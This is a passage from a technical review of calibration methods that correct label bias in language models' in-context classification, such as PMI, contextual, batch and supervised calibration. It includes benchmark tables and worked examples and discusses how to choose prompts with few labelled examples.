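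|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| TREC | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| SST-2 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| AG News | 75.4 | 75.4 | 74.7 |
| ARC (Easy) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The task in HellaSwag is to choose the best continuation of a passage, and many of the wrong endings are odd even when read alone. An ending's probability without the passage is therefore useful evidence, which PMI removes.

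Holtzman and colleagues also report that PMI beat contextual calibration on four of five shared tests with this model. However, they took the contextual calibration scores from Zhao and colleagues' paper, and the two teams' set-ups differed. On AG News, the model's uncorrected accuracy was 43.9% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 75.4% in Holtzman and colleagues'. This gap is far larger than the one between the corrected scores, 73.9% and 74.7%, so the comparison is weak evidence about which correction is better.

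To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the sentences in COPA. The original task compares two endings for "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, the model compared how probable "the bar closed" was after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for both options, so competition between synonyms can't affect the comparison. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made that answer about 55 times less probable in the original direction but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

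If competition had been lowering the uncorrected scores, reversing the sentences should have raised them. It raised them for only four of the eight models and lowered them for three, including the largest GPT-3, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. For GPT-3, the experiment is weak support for Holtzman and colleagues' explanation, though they present it as strong support.

### More probability on the options

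Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much competition there could be by adding up the probabilities of all the listed options. The remainder is the probability of everything else the model might write. If "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, so competition can't have changed the answer.

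They tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. Listing the options with letters in the prompt, together with one demonstration, brought their total probability close to 100% for every model. This removed nearly all of the possible competition, but accuracy did not always improve:

- The smaller GPT-3 model curie and Meta's OPT, with 30 billion weights, were most accurate when the options had the least probability. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was −0.84 for both.
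- The largest GPT-3 base model kept about the same accuracy as the probability of the options rose.
- Flan-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had further training, needed to see the options to do well. Their correlations on MMLU were 1.00 and 0.98.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI always raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and Flan-T5, when the options were listed. For base models, they advise leaving the options out of the prompt and using a correction such as PMI. For instruction-tuned models, they advise listing lettered options and using no correction. They tested only questions that each had their own options, so this advice may not apply to tasks with fixed labels.

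They also point out that dividing penalizes an answer the model rates as likely for many different questions, even when it is right, because such an answer has a high reference score. PMI therefore removes competition between synonyms but introduces competition between the questions that share an answer.

### Words from the task's own texts

For fixed labels such as "hate" and "neutral", Fei and colleagues kept the demonstrations in the comparison but replaced "N/A" with words from the task. Their method, domain-context calibration, pools all the words in the unlabelled test texts and draws a random sequence as long as an average text. It repeats this 20 times:

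r(label) = ln of the average of p(label | random text, prompt) over 20 random texts

A random sequence of words from a set of tweets has no overall meaning, but it keeps the vocabulary that pulls a model towards "hate". Fei and colleagues found that 50 unlabelled texts were enough to draw the words from. Like contextual calibration, the method treats the classes as equally common.

They tested GPT-J on 24 datasets and the largest GPT-3 on some of them, with eight random demonstrations and five repetitions. Macro-F1 improved by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, and by up to 37% on the tasks with the most domain label bias. These are probably relative gains, because the gains in points were smaller even on three heavily biased sets of tweets:

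| Model and demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, 8 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Fei and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in GPT-J's reference text. A single random English word worked better than "N/A", which had biased sentiment answers towards "positive". Using as many random words as an average text contains improved results further, as did taking those words from the dataset. Only the words from the dataset removed the bias towards "hate".

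### Texts that the model writes itself

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, did without a collection of texts. They gave the model the usual demonstrations followed by "Review:", let it write a review of its own, and recorded the label probabilities for that review. They repeated this 100 times:

r(label) = ln of the average of p(label | generated text, prompt) over 100 generated texts

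The method rests on Jiang and colleagues' claim that a prompted model captures quite well what texts in each class look like, but estimates poorly how common each class is. They tested this on film reviews with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights, using prompts with different mixtures and orders of four labels. They measured how often a random positive review scored higher than a random negative one, which does not depend on the threshold between the two labels. This figure was typically above 95%, while the model's F1 score hardly reached 80 and varied a lot between prompts. This is good evidence that, on this task, a prompt mostly shifts the scores without changing their order.

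When the classes are unequal, multiplying by their true shares, q(label), adds a third term to the formula:

score(label) = ln p(label | query, prompt) − r(label) + ln q(label)

The last term has no effect when all classes are equally common. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of estimating q without labelled data, but the estimates were so unstable that accuracy often fell below the uncorrected model's. They therefore assumed that all classes are equally common, as the earlier methods do.

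Researchers tested generative calibration on 12 classification tasks and 12 models, from 774 million to 33 billion weights, with two, four and eight demonstrations. It raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points over uncorrected prompting. With four demonstrations, the corrected GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights averaged a macro-F1 of 64, while an uncorrected OPT model twenty times its size averaged 57.

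The generated texts may be one-sided. In one illustration from Jiang and colleagues, both demonstrations are positive, and the model writes reviews such as "pretty darn good." The average score is 0.96 for "positive" and 0.04 for "negative". Part of that imbalance may come from the reviews being favourable rather than from label bias. If real queries are less favourable, the correction would be too strong.

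### The other queries in the batch

Texts with no real content cause a particular problem when a task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model may treat the match as evidence that one follows from the other. Random words can also happen to relate to the demonstrations.

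The details of this explanation are doubtful. A reference that is too high for "entailment" should push the corrected answers away from that label, but Zhou and colleagues report that the corrected answers leaned towards it. Other results show the problem on some sentence-pair tasks but not others. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by 3 to 6 points on QNLI and RTE, but raised it by 3 to 13 points on MNLI and MRPC.

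Zhou and colleagues use real queries instead. Their method, batch calibration, takes a batch of M unlabelled queries and averages each label's log-probability over them:

r(label) = (1/M) × sum over the batch of ln p(label | query, prompt)

The model has to process these queries anyway, so the method needs no extra runs. When queries arrive over time, the user can keep a running average, but a user with only one query has nothing to average. Zhou and colleagues compared batch calibration with uncorrected prompting and three other calibration methods. With one demonstration, batch calibration had the highest average accuracy across 13 classification tasks on both the small and the large version of Google's PaLM 2.

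The method is reliable only if the batch is roughly balanced. Suppose an unbiased model sorts ten messages, eight normal and two urgent. The log-odds of "normal" are 3 for four of the normal messages, 1 for the other four and −2 for the urgent ones, so every answer is right. The average log-odds is (4 × 3 + 4 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. Subtracting it turns the log-odds of 1 into −0.2, so the model labels four normal messages as urgent, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

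### One tweet, three answers

Suppose a model gives a tweet a probability of 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", which is a log-odds of 2.20 for "hate". With "N/A" in place of the tweet, it gives "hate" 0.60. In a batch of five tweets that includes this one, the probabilities of "hate" are 0.97, 0.92, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55. These figures are invented. The reference for domain-context calibration is 0.95 for "hate", which Fei and colleagues measured for GPT-J.

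| Method | Threshold for "hate" | Log-odds subtracted | Log-odds left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.79 | Hate |
| Domain-context calibration | 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.75 | Neutral |
| Batch calibration | 0.87 | 1.88 | 0.31 | Hate |

The last figures come from unrounded values. All three methods start from the same model output and differ only in what they compare it with. Batch calibration's answer also depends on the other tweets. If the last two had probabilities of 0.97 and 0.96, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and the same tweet would be labeled "neutral".

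One cannot tell from the 90% which answer is right. For GPT-J on the real dataset, the high threshold was better on average because it corrected for the model answering "hate" too often.

### Labels of several tokens

The comparisons above work well for one-token labels, but a long label can distort them. To show this, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added an absurd label, a long passage from the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, to the five usual sentiment labels. They then asked Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to label "This product has completely changed my life for the better!" The table shows each method's probabilities for three of the six labels.

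| Label | Uncorrected | Adjusted for length | Contextual calibration | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.13 | 0.20 | under 0.001 | 0.81 |
| Positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | under 0.001 | 0.14 |
| The Dickens passage | under 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The passage is so improbable after a content-free input that dividing by its reference score inflates it enormously. Adjusting for length alone also fails, because a famous passage is as easy to continue as "Business & Finance". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore combine the two corrections. For a label with n tokens, their normalised contextual calibration uses

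score(label) = (1/n) × ln p(label | query, prompt) − r(label)

The reference r(label) is the label's probability after a content-free input, averaged over five such inputs, with the same length adjustment. The method needs no extra data, and it treats the classes as equally common.

With five demonstrations on eight datasets, it beat the next best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points of macro-F1 on each of five models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense then tried other references with the same length adjustment on the smaller Llama model. The figures are average macro-F1 scores.

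| Reference | Without length adjustment | With length adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Content-free inputs | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Random words from the task | 17.7 | 65.6 |
| Generated texts | 22.2 | 62.1 |
| Batch of queries | 22.2 | 65.9 |

Neither correction helped much alone on these datasets, several of which have dozens of labels with long names. Together they added 8 to 12 points, and the choice of reference made a difference of less than 4 points.

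Normalised contextual calibration did worse than no correction on AG News, which has few, short labels. It scored 78.0, against 83.8 for uncorrected prompting and 86.9 for batch calibration without the length adjustment. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the demonstrations already included every label, which left little bias to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found that contextual calibration greatly improved GPT-3 on AG News with four demonstrations. However, they did not balance their demonstrations, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense spread theirs as evenly as possible over the classes.

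The method also needs the probability of every token in every label. Commercial services often don't provide this. OpenAI's, for example, returned probabilities for at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

### Prompts that change with every query

Some systems choose new demonstrations for each query, usually the labelled examples most similar to it. A reference score measured for one prompt then doesn't apply to the next, and measuring a new one each time multiplies the computation. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes estimating the reference from the demonstrations themselves.

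As the model processes a prompt, it assigns a probability to each demonstration's label just before reaching it. The label's surprise is −ln p(correct label), so a probability of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.30 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. In experiments on four two-class tasks, researchers added one demonstration at a time to a fixed prompt. The more surprising the added label was, the further the model's general preference moved towards it.

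The method records ln p for every label at every demonstration and reverses the sign for the correct one. For a demonstration labelled "Positive" to which the model gave 0.1 for "Positive" and 0.9 for "Negative", the two numbers are 2.30 and −0.11. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns these numbers into an adjustment a(label) for each label:

r(label) = −a(label)

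The team trains this network on labelled queries to make the corrected answers right, while the language model stays frozen. A new query then needs no extra run of the language model. The network learns from the class proportions in the training queries, so the method does not assume that the classes are equally common. But the method needs far more labelled data than a few-shot user has.

The main experiment used eight datasets, three demonstrations chosen because they shared words with the query, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures are average accuracies in percent. Batch calibration used one reference score for all queries, while contextual calibration measured a new one for each query.

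| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Contextual calibration | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Batch calibration | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Surprise calibration | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Surprise calibration gained 4.6 and 3.5 points over uncorrected prompting, and about 2 points over batch calibration. Some of its lead over batch calibration may come from extra data, since it trains on labelled queries and batch calibration uses none. On RTE, the two methods' corrected odds were almost perfectly correlated, so surprise calibration's network seems to have learned much the same shift that batch calibration applies.

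### The reference scores side by side

The methods differ in the resources they need as well as in what they measure. In the table, "equal" means the method treats all classes or answer options as equally likely before the model reads the query.

| Method | Reference score comes from | Extra data | Extra model runs | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's answer-only scoring | The answer after "Answer:" | None | One per answer option | Equal |
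| Domain conditional PMI | The answer after a short domain premise | None | One per answer option | Equal |
| Contextual calibration | The label after "N/A" or a similar input | None | One per content-free input | Equal |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | About 50 unlabelled texts | 20 per prompt | Equal |
| Generative calibration | Texts that the model writes | None | 100 generated texts per prompt | Equal |
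| Batch calibration | The average over a batch of queries | The unlabelled queries | None | Equal within the batch |
| Normalised contextual calibration | Content-free inputs, adjusted for label length | None | Five per label | Equal |
| Surprise calibration | A network that processes the model's surprise at each demonstration | Labelled queries | One per training query | Learned from the labelled queries |

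## Does calibration make results independent of the prompt?

Calibration makes accuracy less dependent on the prompt, but much of the dependence remains. Lu and colleagues found that most failing prompts led the model to give one label far too often, the fault that calibration targets. They applied contextual calibration to the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, using two demonstrations in every possible order. Calibration made accuracy much higher, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

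This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that calibration usually made results more stable across prompts for the largest GPT-3 model but not for the smallest, which is much closer in size to GPT-2.

### What subtracting a constant can repair

Moving the threshold between two labels keeps the queries in the same order, so it may not make results independent of the prompt. The table gives invented log-odds of "Positive" for four reviews, each scored with three prompts.

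| Review | Correct label | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Positive | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Good | Positive | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Poor | Negative | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Awful | Negative | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after subtracting the column's average | | 100% | 50% | 0% |

All the log-odds are above zero, so the model answers "Positive" every time and gets half of the reviews right with each prompt. Subtracting the average, as batch calibration does, makes every answer with prompt A correct, because the positive reviews already had higher log-odds than the negative ones.

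With prompt B, the scores barely change from one review to another. Subtracting 2.0 produces two positive and two negative answers, but the answers are no better than guesses. With prompt C, the scores rank the reviews backwards, so the correction makes every answer wrong, and no other threshold would get more than half of them right.

Calibration therefore made these three prompts less alike. Lu and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result. But if most of their failing prompts resembled prompt A and some resembled the other two, calibration would raise their average accuracy but still leave a wide spread.

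### Models that give one answer to everything

Guo and Yuan, in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied prompts with which a model almost always gives the same label, whatever the query. They call this label collapse. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 write from left to right, as GPT-3 does. LLaDA, its chat version LLaDA-Instruct and the separately trained iLLaDA are diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds.

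The demonstrations were film reviews or statements to classify for safety. Guo and Yuan labelled them with 20 pairs of words, from obvious choices such as "positive" and "negative" to unrelated ones such as "circle" and "square". They arranged the same demonstrations in four ways: alternating labels, one class followed by the other, blocks of up to three, and a random order. Prompts had 4 to 30 demonstrations, with class sizes equal or differing by one, and each prompt was tested on 200 queries, half from each class.

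The table shows what percentage of each model's answers were the first word of the pair, after eight demonstrations with alternating labels. For an unbiased model, this would be near 50%.

| Label pair | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong / weak | 49 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 48 |
| positive / negative | 89 | 50 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| quiet / loud | 100 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
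| cat / dog | 58 | 53 | 82 | 100 | 59 |
| safe / unsafe | 35 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| circle / square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

"Strong" and "weak" were the only labels that worked for all five models. Changing only the label words to "quiet" and "loud", with the same film reviews in the same order, made four of the models collapse.

Neither majority label bias nor recency bias explains these results. The classes were balanced, and every prompt in the table ended with the second label of the pair, while most of the collapses were towards the first. The model's preference without any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 combinations of model and label pair. Word frequency did not predict the direction. Where one word of a pair was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model collapsed towards the more common word in 7 of 14 cases,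 which counts against the simplest form of common token bias.

Rearranging the demonstrations helped with only some label pairs. The models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 tests with at least four demonstrations. With "cat" and "dog", LLaDA-Instruct collapsed towards "cat" when the labels alternated and towards "dog" when they were grouped by class.

### Why accuracy can hide the problem

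An accuracy of about 50%, like GPT-3's on WiC, doesn't show whether a model has collapsed to one label or is guessing at random. A different threshold might be enough to fix a collapsed model.

F1 scores can be even more misleading. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested how well language models find faults in computer logs, using equal numbers of normal and faulty incidents. A model that always answered "anomaly" would find all the faults and be right half the time. Its F1 score for that class would be 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, although it had not distinguished faulty incidents from normal ones. Patel and colleagues therefore also report how often each model predicts an anomaly.

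This check doesn't require the correct answers, only a set of queries known to be roughly balanced. For users who can see the label probabilities, Guo and Yuan propose another check, averaging the log-odds over the queries. An average above 3 or below −3 identified collapse with 92.5% precision and caught 84.7% of cases. A log-odds of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%.

### How well calibration repaired collapsed models

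Guo and Yuan applied several corrections to 86 combinations of model and label pair, each with eight demonstrations. The uncorrected scores had collapsed in 45 of them.

| Method | Reference score comes from | Rebalanced, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI (modified) | The same query without demonstrations | 4 |
| Contextual calibration | "N/A" and two similar inputs | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | 16 |
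| Batch calibration | The average over the test queries | 45 |

We can infer little from the PMI result about Holtzman and colleagues' original method, which used a short premise as its reference. The modified version compares the query's score with and without the demonstrations, so it also subtracts whatever the model could predict from the query alone. It unbalanced 5 of the 41 combinations that had been working, while contextual calibration unbalanced 2.

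Contextual calibration failed when the bias it measured was much smaller than the bias on real queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt raises the log-odds of "circle" by 6 on average for real queries but by only 3 for "N/A". Subtracting 3 leaves an average bias of 3, so the model still answers "circle" nearly every time.

Guo and Yuan calculated the ratio of the two biases for the 38 most severe collapses. In this example, the ratio is 0.5. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 collapses with a ratio below 0.55, and four of the five with a ratio of 0.8 or more. The gap between the two biases can also widen as a prompt gets longer. With the labels "positive" and "negative", the correction kept LLaDA balanced up to 16 demonstrations, but by 24 the model was again answering "positive" every time.

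Batch calibration's perfect score is weak evidence, because subtracting the average of a balanced set of queries will usually split the answers fairly evenly, even if the scores are meaningless. The stronger evidence is that accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases, and reached at least 89% in 25 of them. In those 36 cases, the model was still separating the two classes, and only the threshold was wrong. In the other nine, the corrected scores carried no information about the query, as with prompt B above.

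The gap between the methods was wider with four labels. On AG News, with various sets of four label words, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases, while contextual calibration repaired only 49. Two versions of another diffusion model, Dream, failed differently. Given 12 or more demonstrations, they wrote none of the four label words, so correcting the scores of those words would not fix the written answers.

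Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to find where the bias lies, not as a fix to deploy, because it needs a batch of queries. Their 200 test queries were also perfectly balanced across labels, which a user cannot arrange without knowing the answers.

Calibration may not balance the answers even when the queries are balanced. Patel and colleagues found that neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently balanced them on their computer logs. One possible reason is that subtracting the average score makes the scores average zero but does not ensure that half of them fall on each side of zero. If five log-odds are 3, 3, 3, 3 and −7, the average is 1, and four of the five are still positive after it is subtracted.

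### Tests in which calibration did not help

Wang and colleagues tested whether calibration makes answers more consistent when the rating scale is reversed. With Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration raised the share of changed answers by 3.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. PriDe, a correction designed for multiple-choice questions, raised the share of changed answers by 0.7 points and accuracy by 0.9. Neither method showed the expected gain in consistency. The increases in changed answers are small, averaged over five datasets and three draws of demonstrations, and may be due to chance.

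The likely reason is that the model sometimes falls back on the usual meaning of the numbers. It then ranks the reviews backwards, and a shift can't correct that.

Changing how the model did the task had a larger effect. On the three datasets with more than two classes, a prompt format based on comparisons reduced the share of changed answers by 18.1 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. But another format, which used pairwise comparisons, raised the share by 27.8 points and lowered accuracy by 8.9 points.

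Calibration can also harm a model that was doing fairly well. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, used a benchmark made of random strings, so that models had to work from the demonstrations instead of facts they already knew. On one test with the answers "True" and "False", contextual calibration lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 69% to 60% and Qwen3-4B's from 73% to 60%. They attribute the drops to a poor estimate of the bias from the content-free input, which made the correction too large.

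### Fitting a slope as well as a shift

A correction can reverse a wrong ranking if it multiplies the log-odds as well as shifting them:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + b

The shift methods fix w at 1 and estimate only b. For prompt C, w = −1 and b = 1.6 would turn the four scores into 1.1, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, and every answer would be right.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this approach supervised calibration in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*. With more than two classes, they compare each of the other classes with one reference class and fit a slope and a shift for each comparison. A task with five classes therefore needs eight numbers, while a method that fits only shifts needs four.

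Fitting these numbers requires labelled data, which Gundem and colleagues take from the demonstrations themselves:

1. They put some of the demonstrations, say two out of four, in a shorter prompt.
2. The model scores the remaining two, whose correct labels are known.
3. They repeat this with other choices and orders of the demonstrations. Four demonstrations give 12 ordered pairs and so up to 24 scored examples.
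4. They fit the slopes and shifts to these examples by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting classes from scores.

The 24 examples come from only four texts, so the fit could easily reflect quirks of those texts. Gundem and colleagues add two safeguards. One penalises corrections that give different answers for the same text when the shorter prompt changes, and the other limits how far the correction can move from the model's own scores. For a new query, they average the corrected predictions over several shorter prompts.

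They tested the method on nine datasets and three chat models with 7 billion weights each, using 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. On average, it raised macro-F1 by 11.1 points over uncorrected prompting and by 7.1 points over batch calibration, the best of the shift methods. Fitting only the shifts in the same way also beat the other shift methods, so part of the gain comes from using the demonstrations' labels to estimate the bias.

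The most striking result was on SST-5, a task of sorting film reviews into five classes, where random guessing would score about 20%. With eight demonstrations, Qwen2 scored 24% without correction, 25% with other calibration methods and 44% with supervised calibration. Gundem and colleagues attribute this gain to the method's ability to reverse a ranking. As evidence, they cite the rule it learned for choosing "negative" over "very negative", which had an average slope of −0.19 and an average shift of −1.29.

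Those numbers are weak evidence of a useful reversal. Under that rule, the new log-odds of "negative" is above zero only if the old one is below about −6.8, meaning the model gave "very negative" nearly 900 times the probability of "negative". If the averages describe the individual fits, the rule almost never chooses "negative", and most of the improvement probably comes from the corrections to the other classes.

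Supervised calibration does not make results steadier either. Gundem and colleagues report that its scores varied more than those of the other methods, as expected when fitting twice as many numbers to so few examples. It was also slower. With eight demonstrations, 256 queries took 43 seconds using one shorter prompt per query and 260 seconds averaging over six, compared with about 11 seconds for the shift methods.

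### A separate correction for each prompt

Bhatt and Ivanova keep the simple shift but estimate it from labelled questions. Their method, RBCorr, uses about 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, averages the log-probability of each answer option over them, and subtracts these averages from the scores of new questions. This is close to batch calibration, but it uses the labels to ensure that the batch is balanced.

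They tested RBCorr on 12 open models and compared it with the other methods on two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The table gives the base version's accuracy without correction and how many percentage points each method changes it by.

| Task (number of options) | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, short reading questions (2) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
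| Arithmetic (2) | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| SNLI, does a statement follow? (3) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MNLI, does a statement follow? (3) | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics (4) | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

RBCorr and batch calibration gave similar results, so the labels added little on these balanced tests. More balanced answers are not always more accurate. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised accuracy the most but hardly made the answers more balanced, while RBCorr removed much more of the imbalance but raised accuracy only half as much. The instruction-tuned version of the model had less bias before calibration, and RBCorr changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.8 points across ten datasets.

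Bhatt and Ivanova also measured whether a correction calculated for one prompt works for another. They used three prompt formats: the question alone, the question with an instruction, and the question with an instruction and two examples. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that a correction calculated for the new format would have produced.

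| Correction moved to another | Pairs tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | 624 | 10% |
| Model | 1,008 | 10% |
| Dataset | 912 | 22% |

On average, applying a correction estimated on one prompt format to another did not change accuracy. Anyone who uses RBCorr and rewords the instruction therefore has to run about 100 labelled questions through the new prompt to estimate a new correction.

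### Correcting confidence instead of answers

It would help to know which answers to doubt if some prompts still produce bad ones after calibration. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents CalibFormer, a confidence calibration method that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right but does not change the answer.

CalibFormer is a small transformer with about 610,000 weights. Like surprise calibration, it uses the model's predictions of the demonstrations' labels. At every step, CalibFormer receives the probabilities of the model's top two labels, whether the model's previous prediction was right, and two measures of how much probability the model gave the previous correct label. It uses these to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the query is correct.

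Dhar and colleagues then rescale the label probabilities so that the highest equals this estimate. If a model gives "Positive" 95% but has been wrong on many of the demonstrations, CalibFormer might lower that probability to 60%. A user could send such cases to a person.

CalibFormer was trained on three language models and ten tasks, then tested on eight new tasks and four other models. The table shows the average calibration error, in percent, with randomly chosen demonstrations.

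| Model | Uncorrected | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 4.9 |

A simpler method, fitting a single temperature to the model's predictions on the demonstrations, has much of the same effect and reduced Phi-4-mini's error to 9.1%. A method that corrects for label bias increased the error to 27.8%, which shows how different the two kinds of calibration are.

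CalibFormer can't fix a bad prompt. If there are two labels and the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, the other label is the better choice, but rescaling can't lower the top label's probability below 50%. CalibFormer can also make confidence estimates slightly less accurate for a model that was already well calibrated, as happened with Qwen3.5-9B on a few datasets.

### Hidden probabilities, free-form answers and rare classes

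All of these methods need the probabilities of the labels, but many commercial services provide few or none of them. A user can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but the estimates are rough, and Bhatt and Ivanova also expect this approach to be less precise. If the true probability of "Positive" is 95%, all 20 answers in a sample of 20 will be "Positive" about 36% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. CalibFormer still worked fairly well in a simulation with 20 samples per answer, but Dhar and colleagues note that the extra requests add to the cost.

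Free-form answers are even harder to calibrate. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that methods for correcting output probabilities need a known set of labels, which a summary or an essay does not have. Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, which suits short answers whose remaining words are easy to predict.

Saglam and Kalogerias propose changing the prompt's embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Their method tries small random changes to these numbers and repeatedly moves them in directions that make the demonstrated answers more probable. The model then answers the query. The method needs no list of labels. On 12 tasks, most of which require a written answer, it raised average accuracy from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2. But each query needs many extra forward passes, which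 take up to about a minute in the slowest case, and the method works only on models whose embeddings the user can change.

Unequal class sizes are a problem even when the probabilities are available. Suppose 20 of 1,000 log entries are faulty. A correction that pushes the answers towards an even split will flag about 500 entries, and at most 4% of them will be real faults. RBCorr estimates the bias from balanced questions, so the mix of incoming queries doesn't distort the estimate. However, it still treats every answer as equally likely, so the user has to adjust for the true proportions.

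## Can a good prompt be found without extra labelled examples?

Calibration doesn't help if the model can't separate the classes with a given prompt, so a user still has to choose a format, a set of demonstrations and an order. The obvious method is to test several prompts on labelled examples and keep the best. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that researchers had been using far more of them for this than the term "few-shot" suggests, and had therefore overestimated what models can do with a few examples.

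Perez and colleagues use the term tuned few-shot learning for the common practice of putting only a few demonstrations in the prompt but choosing that prompt with a large development set. They count GPT-3's original tests as tuned because Brown and colleagues made choices using development data. In true few-shot learning, the few examples are the only labelled data, and the experimenter must use them to choose everything, including the wording. Someone with hundreds of labelled examples could train a model on them, so Perez and colleagues think it fairer to compare tuned prompting with ordinary supervised learning on the same total amount of data.

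### Choosing a prompt with five examples

In the true few-shot setting, the same examples have to serve as both the demonstrations and the test of a prompt. Perez and colleagues tried two standard rules for choosing a prompt this way.

Cross-validation leaves out one example at a time. With five examples, the model predicts the label of each one after reading the other four as demonstrations. A prompt format's score is the average of −ln p(correct label), and the lowest score is best. The probabilities below are invented and describe a task with two labels and three examples.

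| Example left out | Probability of its correct label, format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Average of −ln p | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Both formats get every label right, so accuracy would give a tie, but the average favours format A.

Under minimum description length, the model predicts each example's label using the examples before it, so it predicts the first label with no demonstrations, the second after one, and so on. The name comes from data compression, since labels that a format predicts well can be stored in less space. This rule needs only one forward pass, because the model computes a probability for every label as it processes the prompt.

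Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion weights, on 41 kinds of fact from LAMA. For each kind, they chose among about 12 wordings using five labelled examples, and averaged the results over all 120 orders of the examples. The two selection rules, cross-validation and minimum description length, barely beat a random choice. The wordings these rules picked scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, and closed 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

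Choosing a prompt this way was also risky. For most model sizes up to 6.7 billion weights, the wording chosen by cross-validation beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. With the largest model, the chosen wording was sometimes far worse than average, with a drop of 40% in one case out of twenty. Using more computation or more examples, up to 40, did not consistently improve the results. On RTE, CB and WiC, which had only three or four prompts to choose from, the selection rules often picked a below-average one.

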